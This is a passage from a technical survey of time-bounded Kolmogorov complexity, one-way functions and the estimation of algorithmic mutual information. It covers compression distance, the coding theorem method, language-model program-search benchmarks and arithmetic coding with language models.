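The closest results concern a related problem, the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, which is to find the size of the smallest logical circuit that computes a function given as a complete table of values. Versions in which the table has gaps, or the function has several output bits, are NP-hard under randomized reductions. Ilango, in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, proved a reduction for circuits that may also consult a random function, and regards it as the strongest evidence so far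 that the original problem is NP-complete. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) proved NP-hardness for several related problems, but only under two unproved assumptions, one about cryptography and one about the length of logical proofs. Proving the original problem NP-complete is difficult partly because, according to *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity* (2017), doing so under some restricted kinds of reduction would imply lower bounds on circuit size that researchers expect to be true but can't prove.

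### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. Candidates include multiplying two large primes, but nobody has proved that any function is one-way. Private-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard on average" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, gets K^t wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings for all sufficiently large n. The equivalence holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1+ε)n, where ε > 0.

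The word "mildly" matters because, as with K, guessing the length of x is already right to within d log n bits for all but about one string in n^d. Liu and Pass showed that if K^t is mildly hard to compute exactly, it is also mildly hard to compute to within d log n bits, for every constant d. So improving even slightly on the success rate of this guess would break every one-way function.

Liu and Pass use the hardness of the problem to build a one-way function. Suppose programs need not mark their own end, so that every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits, for some constant c. The input is a number l between 1 and n + c, followed by n + c bits. The function runs the first l of these bits as a program for t steps, then outputs l and whatever the program printed.

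If someone could invert this function, they could compute K^t(z) by asking the inverter for an input that produces (l, z) for l = 1, 2, 3, .... The smallest l for which the inversion succeeds is K^t(z). The inverter may sometimes fail, possibly on exactly the strings we care about, but we can bound the fraction of strings affected. If K^t(z) = w, the function outputs (w, z) with probability at least 2^-w/(n+c), because one of the 2^w programs of length w prints z. Since w is at most n + c, this probability is at least 1/(2^c (n+c)) times 2^-n, the probability of z under fair coin tosses. So if the inverter fails with probability q on the function's outputs, it fails on at most a fraction q·2^c·(n+c) of all strings. A good enough inverter would therefore compute K^t for nearly all strings, contradicting the hardness of K^t. This makes the function slightly hard to invert, and a standard construction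 by Andrew Yao turns it into a fully one-way function.

Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai, and later Eric Allender and co-authors, showed that K^t is hard to compute in the worst case if one-way functions exist. Their argument uses a one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. The generator's output has a low K^t, because the seed and the generator's code are enough to print it, while a string of real coin tosses almost always has a high K^t. An efficient algorithm that computed K^t for every string would therefore tell the two apart.

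The argument fails for an algorithm that is right on most strings but not all. If the seed has half as many bits as the n-bit output, only one string in 2^(n/2) is an output of the generator, and the algorithm could be wrong on every output. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator whose output is only a few multiples of log n bits longer than its seed, and which loses hardly any of the seed's randomness. For example, let f be a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output, and let h be a random function whose short value h(s) on a random input s looks random to anyone who knows only f(s) and h. The generator outputs f(s), h and h(s). If h(s) has 40 bits, the outputs make up one in 2^40 of the strings of their length, and for strings of a million bits, 2^40 is about n². An algorithm that is wrong on a much smaller fraction of strings must be right on most of the outputs, so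 it breaks the generator. For one-way functions that map several inputs to the same output, Liu and Pass use hashing to keep the loss of randomness small.

A related equivalence holds for K itself. Rahul Ilango, Hanlin Ren and Rahul Santhanam showed that one-way functions exist exactly when K is hard to approximate well on average, for strings from some efficient random source. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) extends this to compressing strings to nearly their shortest length. So if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could estimate K well for typical outputs of any efficient source, even though K is uncomputable and the algorithm would still fail on some strings.

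### Hardness in the worst case

Allender and co-authors proved unconditionally in *Power from Random Strings* (2006) that every problem solvable in exponential time reduces, by polynomial-size circuits, to recognising the strings whose Kt is at least half their length. They also showed that the exponential-time problems are exactly those that a nondeterministic machine, which can guess solutions and check them, can solve in polynomial time if it can look up which strings have high Kt. If P = NP and Kt were easy to compute, all exponential-time problems would therefore be solvable in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. So if P = NP, K^t would be easy to compute but Kt would still be hard.

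Even so, nobody has proved unconditionally that Kt takes more than polynomial time to compute, and Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira call this a long-standing open problem. The 2006 paper also considers KT, which adds the running time itself to the program length, where Kt adds only its logarithm. It shows that an efficient randomized algorithm can factor integers if it has access to the set of strings with high KT. This reduction is also unconditional, but concluding from it that KT is hard to compute requires assuming that factoring is hard.

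Allender and Hirahara proved that, if one-way functions exist, K^t of an n-bit string is hard to approximate even within a factor of n^(1-o(1)), which is nearly n. They also proved without assumptions that computing KT is at least as hard as computing determinants, but determinants are quick to compute, so this is not evidence that computing KT is infeasible.

The one unconditional lower bound close to Kt concerns rKt, in which the program may toss coins and must output x with probability at least 2/3. Igor Oliveira proved in 2019 that no efficient randomized algorithm computes it. The proof assumes that one does and derives a contradiction:

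1. An algorithm for rKt tells strings with short descriptions from random ones, and a known construction turns such a test into an efficient method for learning any small circuit from examples.
2. The existence of such a learning method implies that some problem solvable in randomized exponential time has no polynomial-size circuits.
3. But every such problem reduces to rKt by polynomial-size circuits, so if rKt were easy, they would all have polynomial-size circuits.

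The same proof would work for Kt if the learning method in its first step were deterministic, but nobody has managed to make it so. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves further unconditional bounds for versions of Kt in which the program may guess.

### An encrypted file

Suppose m is a message of 8 million random bits. We choose a random 128-bit key, expand it into an 8-million-bit stream r with a pseudorandom generator, and encrypt the message as y = m XOR r.

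For any fixed key, different messages give different ciphertexts, so y is as random as m and K(y) is about 8 million bits. Given m, a program can print y using only the 128-bit key and the generator's code, so K(y|m) is about 128 bits plus a constant. The algorithmic mutual information between m and y is therefore nearly 8 million bits. The Shannon mutual information is also nearly 8 million bits, because an observer who knows the message is uncertain only about the key.

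The generator takes a fraction of a second to run, so K^t(y|m), like K(y|m), is about 128 bits plus a constant for any reasonable t. The time limit applies only to the program that prints y, and the search for that program can take far longer. There are about 3·10^38 possible keys, and a computer that tried 10^18 a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

Now suppose we use a one-time pad instead, so r consists of 8 million coin tosses. Then m and y are independent random strings, so their Shannon mutual information is exactly zero and their algorithmic mutual information is zero up to a small error.

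An observer without the key can't tell these two cases apart, because the generator's output by definition passes every polynomial-time test of randomness. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives this standard definition. Suppose an efficient procedure could estimate I(m:y) to within 3.9 million bits in both cases. We could then test whether a stream r came from the generator by drawing a random m and running the procedure on m and m XOR r. An answer below 4 million would mean that r was random, and an answer above 4 million would mean that it came from the generator. The generator's output would then fail an efficient test of randomness, which contradicts the definition.

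So efficient algorithms can't guarantee noticeably better accuracy than always guessing 4 million, and if the programs have no time limit, no algorithm can. A fast compressor can't use m to shorten y either. With a one-time pad, the chance of saving 20 bits is at most about one in a million, so a fast compressor that regularly saved 20 bits on y would also break the generator.

The encryption example rules out a guarantee for all pairs, but good estimates may still be possible for particular kinds of data, because most pairs of files that people want to compare were not designed to hide what they share. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira make a similar point about machine learning, which works well on natural data even though the general learning problems are hard. One response, usable information, counts only what a fixed family of predictors can exploit, so the encrypted pair gets a value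 near zero if no predictor in the family can break the cipher.

### When the two formulas disagree

Without time limits, K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y) and K(x) - K(x|y) agree up to a logarithmic error, by the symmetry of information. The proof lists every pair that any program of a given length prints, which takes exponential time, so it doesn't work for K^t. In the encryption example the two formulas still agree, because the key turns m into y as easily as it turns y into m, but they differ when only one direction is easy.

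Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas proved in 1993 that symmetry fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist, as *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) recounts. Let f be a one-to-one one-way function from n-bit strings to n-bit strings, let x be random, and let y = f(x). Both strings look random, so K^t(x) and K^t(y) are each about n. Given x, a fixed program computes y, so K^t(y|x) is a constant and K^t(x,y) is about n. But for any constant c, K^t(x|y) can't be at most c log n for many x, because we could then invert f on those x by running the roughly n^c programs that short on y and checking whether f maps any of the results to y.

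To see how large the disagreement can be, suppose n = 10,000 and inverting f takes at least 2^5,000 steps, which is a strong assumption. With a limit of t = 10^12 steps, trying all programs of l bits takes about 2^(l+40) steps, so K^t(x|y) must be at least about 4,960 for most x. The formulas then give:

| Formula | Shared information, in bits |
|---|---|
| K^t(x) + K^t(y) - K^t(x,y) | about 10,000 |
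| K^t(y) - K^t(y\|x) | about 10,000 |
| K^t(x) - K^t(x\|y) | at most about 5,040 |

With a time limit, the information that y contains about x can differ from the information that x contains about y, so any definition of a time-bounded I(x:y) has to specify which one it measures. The natural choice for valuing a prompt p for an output z is K^t(z) - K^t(z|p), since the question is how much the prompt helps to produce the output.

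Detlef Ronneburger proved in 2004 that symmetry of information fails for Levin's Kt, without assuming that one-way functions exist. Jinqiao Hu, Yahel Manor and Oliveira proved the same for rKt in 2026. According to Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, an unconditional proof that symmetry fails for K^t with a polynomial limit would settle long-standing open problems in complexity theory.

### Descriptions with a shared random string

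Several recent theorems use pK^t, a probabilistic variant of K^t that Halley Goldberg, Valentine Kabanets, Zhenjian Lu and Oliveira introduced in 2022. It assumes that the sender and receiver of a description both see the same random string r. pK^t(x) is the smallest k such that, for at least two thirds of all t-bit strings r, some program of at most k bits outputs x within t steps when given r. The program may depend on r, whereas rK^t requires a single program that works for at least two thirds of the random strings.

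The shared string r lets us turn probabilities into short descriptions. Suppose a fast random source outputs x with probability 2^-1000. If we ran the source on about 3·2^1000 random seeds, at least one would probably produce x. We could then describe x by that seed's position, which takes about 1,002 bits. The list of seeds is too long to share, but r can specify a simple hash function that computes the seed at any position. This works as long as any two of the seeds are independent of each other. The receiver computes the seed at the stated position and runs the source once. So pK^t(x) is at most about 1,000 bits plus a term that is logarithmic in the lengths involved.

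Hirahara, Lu and Oliveira applied the same idea to Levin's measure. Their pKt(x) is the smallest k such that the Levin complexity of x given r is at most k for at least two thirds of the strings r of 2^k bits. Pass uses a version in which a language model replaces the universal machine. Under plausible assumptions about how little randomness adds to the power of algorithms, pKt, rKt and Kt are close to each other.

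Hirahara, Lu and Oliveira also proved that one-way functions exist if and only if symmetry of information fails on average for pKt. It fails on average if there are an efficient random source of pairs of n-bit strings (x, y) and a polynomial q such that, for every constant c and all large enough n, pKt(x) + pKt(y|x) exceeds pKt(x,y) by more than c log n with probability at least 1/q(n). So if one-way functions exist, K^t is hard to compute on average, and the formulas for shared information also disagree on pairs that an efficient program can generate.

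The difficulty of estimating pK^t also depends on how much error in the time limit is acceptable. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that may consult an oracle for a problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems that starts with NP and adds further rounds of guessing and checking. The task is to tell strings with complexity at most s under the limit t from strings whose complexity exceeds s by at least a logarithmic term even under a longer limit. If the longer limit is t plus a polynomial in n, the task has an efficient randomized algorithm for every such oracle exactly when every problem in NP has one. If the longer limit is a polynomial in t, the task has an efficient randomized algorithm for every such oracle exactly when every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average.

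## Using file compressors and program search

No efficient method can guarantee a good estimate of algorithmic mutual information for every pair of files, but a file compressor returns some number for any pair, usually within seconds. The oldest substitute for I(x:y) replaces K(x) with C(x), the length of the file that a program such as gzip produces when it compresses x. For the joint complexity, one joins the two files end to end and compresses the result, xy. The estimate of what they share is

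C(x) + C(y) - C(xy).

If y repeats passages from x, the compressor can store them as short references to the earlier copy, so C(xy) is smaller than C(x) + C(y).

### The normalized compression distance

The raw saving means little without the size of the files. Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2005), in *Clustering by Compression*, give the example of genomes. Two mitochondrial genomes of 18,000 bases that differ in 9,000 places are very different, but two nuclear genomes of three billion bases with the same number of differences are almost identical. Their normalized compression distance therefore divides by the larger code length:

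NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) - min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose x compresses to 80 KB, y to 100 KB and the joined file to 150 KB. Storing y after x takes another 150 - 80 = 70 KB, so the normalized compression distance is 70/100 = 0.7. The estimated shared information is 80 + 100 - 150 = 30 KB, or 0.3 of the larger compressed length. In general, the distance is 1 minus this fraction, so it is 0 for files that share everything and 1 for files that share nothing. It is the normalized information distance with compressed length C in place of Kolmogorov complexity K. It is easy to compute, but no algorithm can approximate the normalized information distance from above or from below.

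The theory of the distance assumes a "normal" compressor, which satisfies four conditions up to an error of order log n:

- C(xx) = C(x), so a second copy of a file costs nothing.
- C(xy) ≥ C(x), so adding a file never shortens the result.
- C(xy) = C(yx), so the order doesn't matter.
- C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz), which makes the direct distance between two files no longer than the route through a third.

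Cilibrasi and Vitányi also prove that NCD detects any similarity that a broad class of computable distances detects, provided that C(xy) is close to K(xy). If C(xy) exceeds K(xy) by at most a bits, and x and y are at distance d under some measure in the class, then NCD(x,y) is at most d + a/max(C(x), C(y)), up to a small term. But nobody can compute a, so there is no way to tell whether the condition holds.

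### Errors of either sign

A decompressor followed by the compressed file is a program that prints x, so C(x) cannot be below K(x) by more than a constant. Let e(x) = C(x) - K(x) be the number of bits that the compressor fails to save. Apart from the few bits that mark where x ends inside xy,

C(x) + C(y) - C(xy) = I(x:y) + e(x) + e(y) - e(xy).

Each e is positive or zero, up to a constant, but the last one is subtracted, so the total error can be positive or negative.

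A compressor's estimate can be far too low. For example, let x be a million random bits and let y be x XOR the first million binary digits of π. Ordinary compressors find only repeated passages and uneven frequencies, and they find neither in the digits of π. Each file takes about a million bits and the joined file takes about two million, so the estimate is near zero. The true I(x:y) is nearly a million bits, because a short program that computes π can turn x into y.

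The estimate is far too high when x and y are both the first million binary digits of π. A compressor with a long enough memory compresses xy by storing the digits once and then a reference to them, so C(x), C(y) and C(xy) are each about a million bits, and so is the estimate. The true value is K(x), which is much smaller because a short program can print the digits.

An estimate of mutual information computed from three upper bounds on complexity is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. I(x:y) is at most the smaller of C(x) and C(y), up to a constant, but this bound does not depend on C(xy), so it cannot distinguish related files from unrelated ones. By Chaitin's argument about formal systems, no calculation can certify a large lower bound on I(x:y).

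A better compressor can also give a worse answer. The expectation in *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) is that results improve as the compressor improves, but Cilibrasi and Vitányi point out that this need not happen, because the formula subtracts and divides. Suppose K(x) and K(y) are 100 KB and K(xy) is 150 KB, so that the files share 50 KB. If one compressor gives 120, 120 and 190 KB, its estimate is exactly 50 KB, because its errors happen to cancel. A second compressor that gives 105, 105 and 185 KB is better on every file, but its estimate is 25 KB. Cilibrasi and Vitányi did not notice this behaviour in their experiments, but since the true values are unknown, an experiment would reveal it only if the distances looked wrong.

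A compressor's errors cancel in the common case where two texts are unrelated. If it uses about one bit per letter more than necessary on English, it does so on x, on y and on both halves of xy, so the estimate C(x) + C(y) − C(xy) is still near zero. If the texts share a long passage s, the excess on s counts twice in C(x) + C(y) and once in C(xy), so the estimate is about C(s), the code length of the passage, rather than K(s).

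Gzip adds 18 bytes of header and checksum to each file. The formula adds these bytes twice and subtracts them once, which contributes 144 bits of apparent shared information. The estimate is also negative whenever the normalized compression distance exceeds 1, as Cilibrasi and Vitányi saw with gzip and bzip2. I(x:y) itself never falls below zero by more than a constant.

### How far back a compressor looks

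Gzip replaces a repeated passage with an instruction to go back at most 32 KB and copy up to 258 bytes. If x is 20 KB of random bytes and we compress it followed by an exact copy, every byte of the copy lies 20 KB after its original, so about 80 instructions encode the copy. If x is 100 KB long, the original is always out of reach and gzip stores the copy in full.

| Random file and its exact copy | C(x) | C(xx) | Estimated shared information | NCD |
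|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 KB | about 20 KB | about 20 KB | about 20 KB | near 0 |
| 100 KB | about 100 KB | about 200 KB | about 0 | about 1 |

The true shared information is the whole file in both cases. Gzip also fails to detect the copy of the 20 KB file if we reverse the copy's bytes. Reversal changes I(x:y) by at most a constant, but it cuts the gzip estimate from about 20 KB to about 0. Reversing the copy again raises the estimate back to about 20 KB, so the estimate fails the conservation test.

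*Clustering with Compression for the Historian* (Black, 2011) shows this limit with real documents. It compared archive summaries of criminal cases from colonial Quito, with one file per decade. The file for 1781–1790 is 231 KB. With zlib, which uses the same method as gzip, its distance from itself was 0.975, slightly more than its distance of 0.972 from the file for the next decade. Its distance from itself was 0.288 with bzip2 and 0.002 with lzma. Both of these compressors also put neighbouring decades closest, as one would expect, while nearly all of zlib's distances were between 0.972 and 0.983. On the whole collection, lzma took about seven times as long as zlib.

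Bzip2 sorts its input in blocks of up to 900 KB, so it can match passages much further apart than gzip can. Even so, a distance of 0.288 means that the formula counts only 71% of the file's code length as shared with an exact copy. *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega, 2005) had already studied this effect in bzip2, gzip and PPMZ, which represent the three main types of compressor. According to Black, it found that a file's distance from itself is normally 0.2 to 0.3 with bzip2 and up to 0.1 with gzip, as long as the data fit within the compressor's limits. With PPMZ, which has no such limit, the distance was always below about 0.104. *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification* (Cebrián Ramos, 2007) recommends that the joined file fit comfortably within the window or block.

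Borbely (2015), in *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware*, tested files of up to 51 MB. None of bzip2, zlib, lzma and PPMZ satisfied C(xx) = C(x) up to a logarithmic term, and lzma's error jumped at about 8 MB. She then tried to sort 500 malicious Android apps into four families by matching each app to the nearest of four reference apps, one chosen at random from each family. Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time.

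| Compressor | All files | References under 200 KB | All files under 200 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| lzma | 59.7% | 82.5% | 75.9% |
| PPMZ | 44.4% | 66.7% | 75.9% |
| zlib | 33.3% | 29.2% | 37.9% |
| bzip2 | 29.8% | 75.4% | 89.7% |

Choosing small reference files more than doubled the accuracy of bzip2. Borbely also tried cutting both files into chunks and placing similar chunks next to each other, which raised bzip2's accuracy from 29.8% to 52.2% with the same references. PPMZ came closest to meeting the theoretical condition C(xx) = C(x) but was never the most accurate compressor.

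### Clustering and classification

Cilibrasi and Vitányi's own evidence comes from clustering. They computed the distance between every pair of files in a collection, then searched for the tree that best fits the distances. From the complete mitochondrial DNA of 24 species, the method rebuilt the family tree that biologists accept. They also tested it on 36 pieces of music, 12 each of pop, jazz and classical, after removing composers' names and titles from the files. It sorted the pieces by genre with six errors. The method used no knowledge of biology or music.

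The compressor measures any similarity that makes the joined file shorter, which may not be the similarity the user had in mind. Works by Russian authors grouped by author in the original language but partly by translator in English translation, since a translator's habits of phrasing can also shorten the joined file. The distances also tend to be large, ranging from 0.85 to 1.2 in many of the experiments, so the trees depend on small differences between large numbers.

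Later experiments used deliberately damaged files. Cebrián Ramos replaced random bytes in texts and DNA, and the clusters got worse slowly, though faster for DNA, which has only four letters. Granados, Koroutchev and Rodríguez (2025) distorted texts step by step and clustered them after each step. In collections with a strong structure, the clusters got worse as the structure disappeared, which suggests that the compressors were using more than word frequencies there.

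*Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015) notes that the number of joint compressions grows with the square of the number of files. Comparing every pair in a collection of a thousand files takes 499,500 joint compressions, so computing time limits the size of a collection.

In 2023 a method that classifies text with gzip briefly attracted wide attention. It measures the distance from a new text to every labelled text in a training set, takes the k nearest and chooses their most common label. The published scores were competitive with neural networks on six of seven standard datasets, and higher than those of BERT, a widely used language model, on all five datasets outside the neural models' training data.

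The scores were too high, however, because the experiments used k = 2. Sinai (2023) explains the problem, which Ken Schutte had discovered. If the two nearest texts have different labels, there is no most common label, and the code counted the answer as correct if either label was right. For example, suppose that both neighbours have the right label for 60 of 100 texts, only the nearest does for 10, only the second nearest does for another 10, and neither does for 20. The code reports 80% accuracy, but choosing the nearest neighbour's label gives 70%, as does breaking ties with a coin toss, on average. In *gzip+kNN*, the paper's first author, who writes as bazingagin, replied that this was not a bug, since the code took the maximum accuracy in a tie and an appendix to the paper said so. But a classifier in use could not reach that maximum, because it has to choose a label before anyone knows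 the right one. The same post calls the gzip classifier overhyped but defends the framework behind it.

Clustering and classification test only whether related files are measured as closer than unrelated ones. An error that is about the same for every pair doesn't change which pairs are closer, so the clusters can be good even when the estimates of I(x:y) are wrong by thousands of bits.

### Counting the outputs of small machines

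Vitányi defends compressors by assuming that natural data contain nothing like the digits of π and mostly contain regularities that a good compressor finds. If so, K is not much smaller than the compressed length. Zenil (2020), in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, replies that this assumption gives up what distinguishes algorithmic complexity from Shannon's theory. He cites the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which had about 332,000 sequences in March 2020, most of them without repeated segments even though a short rule generates them.

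One of Zenil's examples, the string 123456789101112..., is weaker than it looks. Consecutive numbers such as 123,456 and 123,457 share their first five digits, so gzip can shorten a long list of them. But Vitányi's assumption is also doubtful for gzip and ordinary text, because language models can encode English in far fewer bits than gzip.

Zenil's alternative uses a theorem of Levin's. If we feed coin tosses to a universal machine as its program, a particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^-l, so strings with short programs come up often. Let m(x) be the probability that the machine prints x and halts. The coding theorem states that

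K(x) = -log m(x) + O(1).

In the coding theorem method, Zenil and colleagues run every Turing machine of a given small size on a blank tape. (A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a fixed number of internal states and a tape for its memory.) They record what each machine prints, use the share of outputs equal to x in place of m(x), and take minus its logarithm as the estimate of K(x). One published set has 15,059,072 machines with three states and two symbols. It gives these values:

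| String | Share of outputs | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 2.0 |
| 00 | 0.101 | 3.3 |
| 0000 | 0.000968 | 10.0 |
| 0101 | 0.000651 | 10.6 |
| 0011 | 0.000321 | 11.6 |

The order is plausible, since 0000 comes out simpler than 0101, and 0101 simpler than 0011. For machines with up to four states, mathematicians already knew the longest a machine can run before halting, so any machine that runs longer will never halt. For larger machines, Zenil's group made an educated guess about when to stop. The number of machines rises more than a thousandfold with each extra state, and running the six-state machines requires a supercomputer.

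The method covers only very short strings. The block decomposition method extends it by cutting a longer string into blocks, adding up the estimates for the distinct blocks, and then adding the logarithm of the number of times each one occurs. For twelve 0s in blocks of four, the estimate is 10.0 + log 3, or about 11.6 bits. For 0000 0011 0101, it is 10.0 + 11.6 + 10.6 = 32.2 bits, about 20 bits more than the string's length of 12 bits.

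Zenil calls the result a candidate upper bound on complexity, but it cannot be one for long strings, because the formula ignores the order of the blocks. There are only 16 different four-bit blocks, and their estimates add up to about 172 bits. A sequence of a million coin tosses contains each block about 15,600 times, which adds about 14 bits per block, so the formula gives about 395 bits for a string whose complexity is about a million bits. Joining two unrelated sequences of this length raises the total only to about 411 bits, so they appear to share 395 + 395 - 411 = 379 bits, nearly all of the estimate for each. With longer blocks, the same problem occurs at longer string lengths.

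### The dispute over the method

Vitányi objects mainly to the O(1) term in the coding theorem. The theorem's proof builds a machine that decodes a complicated code, and the constant includes the length of that machine's description, which he puts at much more than 100 bits. The experiments concern complexities below about 20 bits, so the constant could be much larger than the complexities themselves.

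He also objects that a machine can be universal without being suitable for measuring complexity. Given a universal machine U, let U' run the program q when its input is q written twice, and print 0 otherwise. U' can still compute anything, but its complexities are double those of U, so no constant bounds the difference and the invariance theorem fails. Finally, he objects to a formula in the papers that gives the i-th machine a weight of 1/i, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite, whereas the probabilities in m can add up to at most 1.

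Zenil answers that he does not claim to control the constant or to prove that the method's machine satisfies the invariance theorem. He adds that compressors also have an unknown constant, and that they are useless for strings shorter than about 1,000 bits, which are the ones his method was built for. His main evidence is empirical. Turing machines, cellular automata and tag systems, three very different models of computation, rank short strings similarly, especially the strings that come up most often. The estimates also rise with the number of instructions used by the smallest machine that prints a string, from 2.5 bits for one instruction to 37.6 bits for ten. He also argues that machines like U' are artificial.

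The agreement between models is evidence about the ranking, and a psychologist may need only the ranking to decide which of two short patterns is simpler. The comparison with machine size is weaker evidence, because both numbers come from the same list of machines. Neither comparison determines the constant, and mutual information depends on differences between estimates in bits. For the string 00 and an exact copy of it, the table gives 3.3 + 3.3 - 10.0 = -3.4 bits of shared information.

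### Asking a language model for a short program

One can ask a language model to guess a short program and then run it to check that it works, instead of running every small machine. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, ICLR 2025) turned this into a benchmark in which a model receives a sequence of bytes and has to write the shortest program that prints it. The length of a correct program is always an upper bound on the complexity of the sequence, so a model can't get a good score by accident. Programs may run for at most five seconds, so the bound also holds for time-bounded complexity with that limit.

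The paper's introductory example is a 74-byte (592-bit) sequence made up of some arbitrary numbers, several runs that increase in equal steps, and a repeat of an earlier passage. Gzip's output is longer than the original. Encoding the sequence with a language model's predictions takes 416 bits. A program that lists the arbitrary numbers, generates the runs and copies the repeated passage takes 320 bits.

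The tests used a megabyte each of Wikipedia text, human DNA and speech in three audio formats, split into 128-byte pieces. Random programs in a small special-purpose language generated additional synthetic sequences, which averaged 76 bytes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 wrote Python programs. Yoran and colleagues measured the length of each program after compressing it with gzip, and also trained their own model, SeqCoder, on a million pairs of synthetic programs and sequences. In the following table, a relative length above 1 means the correct programs were longer, on average, than the gzip version of the sequence.

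| Model | Correct, real data | Relative length, real data | Correct, synthetic | Relative length, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36–84% | 1.33–1.94 | 45% | 1.65 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7–36% | 1.58–3.17 | 33% | 2.18 |
| SeqCoder-8B | at most 0.1% | none | 92.5% | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's high success rates on real data are misleading. Yoran and colleagues read 25 correct programs for each kind of data and found that more than 95% of those for real data simply contained the sequence, compared with about 20% for synthetic data. SeqCoder's programs were much shorter than gzip's output, but SeqCoder had learned the regularities of one artificial language, which rarely occur in speech or DNA.

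GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and current models write far better code, so these scores are weak evidence of what a model could do now. A better model would lower the upper bounds, but the difference between two bounds could still be too high or too low, with no way to tell which.

The length of a program also depends on how one encodes it. For their artificial language, Yoran and colleagues did not use gzip, but counted each line as the logarithm of the number of available functions plus the bits needed for the arguments. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) fixes the class of programs in advance. Its sequences use three letters, so a program's length is log 3 = 1.585 bits for each letter it specifies, plus a codeword for its family. A periodic program also needs log L bits to state its period L. The simplest program gets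 about 117,000 times the weight of the most complex, which corresponds to a difference of about 17 bits. Because the class is small enough to list, one can find exactly the shortest program in it that produces a given sequence, but this gives only a complexity relative to that class, at an unknown distance from K.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, reports that when models in another recent test, SuperARC, were asked for the pattern behind a sequence, they still mostly answered with the equivalent of "print the sequence". He thinks the test is partly to blame, because it uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences and allows more than one plausible continuation. For example, a, b, b, c, c continues with c if the rule is to write the nth letter n times, but with d if the rule is to write a once and every later letter twice. The two rules are about equally long, so the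 right continuation is a matter of opinion.

His own test accepts a sequence only if all the rules of nearly minimal length agree on how it continues. He gave it to twelve language models, which had to continue the sequences rather than write programs. A medium-sized model searched for short descriptions of each rule, which avoids listing every possible program. The descriptions are ordinary phrases such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and an item's difficulty is the number of bits that a fixed language model needs to encode the best one. The twelve models did worse on items whose descriptions needed more bits, with a rank correlation of -0.79.

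## Using a language model as the reference machine

A file compressor shortens a text only by using the regularities its designers built in, such as repeated passages. A language model learns spelling, grammar and many facts from its training text, and its predictions can be converted directly into a lossless code. If we also replace the universal machine U with the model, we can compute the shortest description of a text.

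### Turning probabilities into bits

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including an end marker that stops the text. The probability P_M(x|y) that a model M outputs exactly the text x in context y is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token of x and to the end marker that follows.

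Arithmetic coding turns this probability into a string of bits. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into sections, one for each possible first token, in a fixed order and with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. We then divide the actual first token's section in the same way for the second token, and continue until the end marker. The final section has length P_M(x|y). Any number in it identifies x, because a receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and check at each step which section contains the number.

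The end marker keeps the intervals of different texts from overlapping. Without it, the interval for "under the pot" would contain the interval for "under the pot lid".

A long interval contains a number with few binary digits, so a probable text gets a short code. The code length is about -log2 P_M(x|y) bits, so a text with a probability of one in 1,024 takes about 10 bits.

### Random numbers as programs

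Pass uses the same intervals to define a version of Kolmogorov complexity in which M replaces U. Sampling text from M amounts to drawing a random number between 0 and 1, which serves as the program, and printing the text whose interval contains it. The string 1001, for example, fixes the number's first four binary digits, so the number lies between 9/16 and 10/16. If this whole range is inside the interval of x, M prints x whatever the remaining digits are, and we say that the string forces x. K_M(x|y) is the length of the shortest string that forces x in context y.

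Pass proves that K_M(x|y) is at least -log2 P_M(x|y) and less than 2 bits above it. Let q = P_M(x|y) be the length of the interval of x.

For the lower bound, a string of m bits confines the number to a range of length 2^-m. The range fits inside the interval only if 2^-m is at most q, so m must be at least -log2 q.

For the upper bound, some power of two s = 2^-m satisfies q/4 < s ≤ q/2. The multiples of s divide the numbers from 0 to 1 into ranges, each corresponding to an m-bit string. The first multiple of s at or after the interval's left end is less than s from that end, so the range starting at that multiple ends less than 2s after the left end. Since 2s is at most q, the interval's length, the whole range lies inside the interval. Its string therefore forces x, and m < -log2 q + 2 because s > q/4.

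This is the counterpart of Levin's coding theorem, but the constant, which is unknown there, is at most 2 here.

### A three-token example

Suppose someone asks M where the spare key is, and the answer z is "under the pot". The prompt p is the hint "It's beneath a pot." Suppose M gives the answer these probabilities:

| Token | Without the hint | With the hint | Base-two log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
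| under | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.25 | -1 |
| pot | 0.05 | 0.8 | 4 |
| end marker | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| whole answer | 0.002 | 0.128 | 6 |

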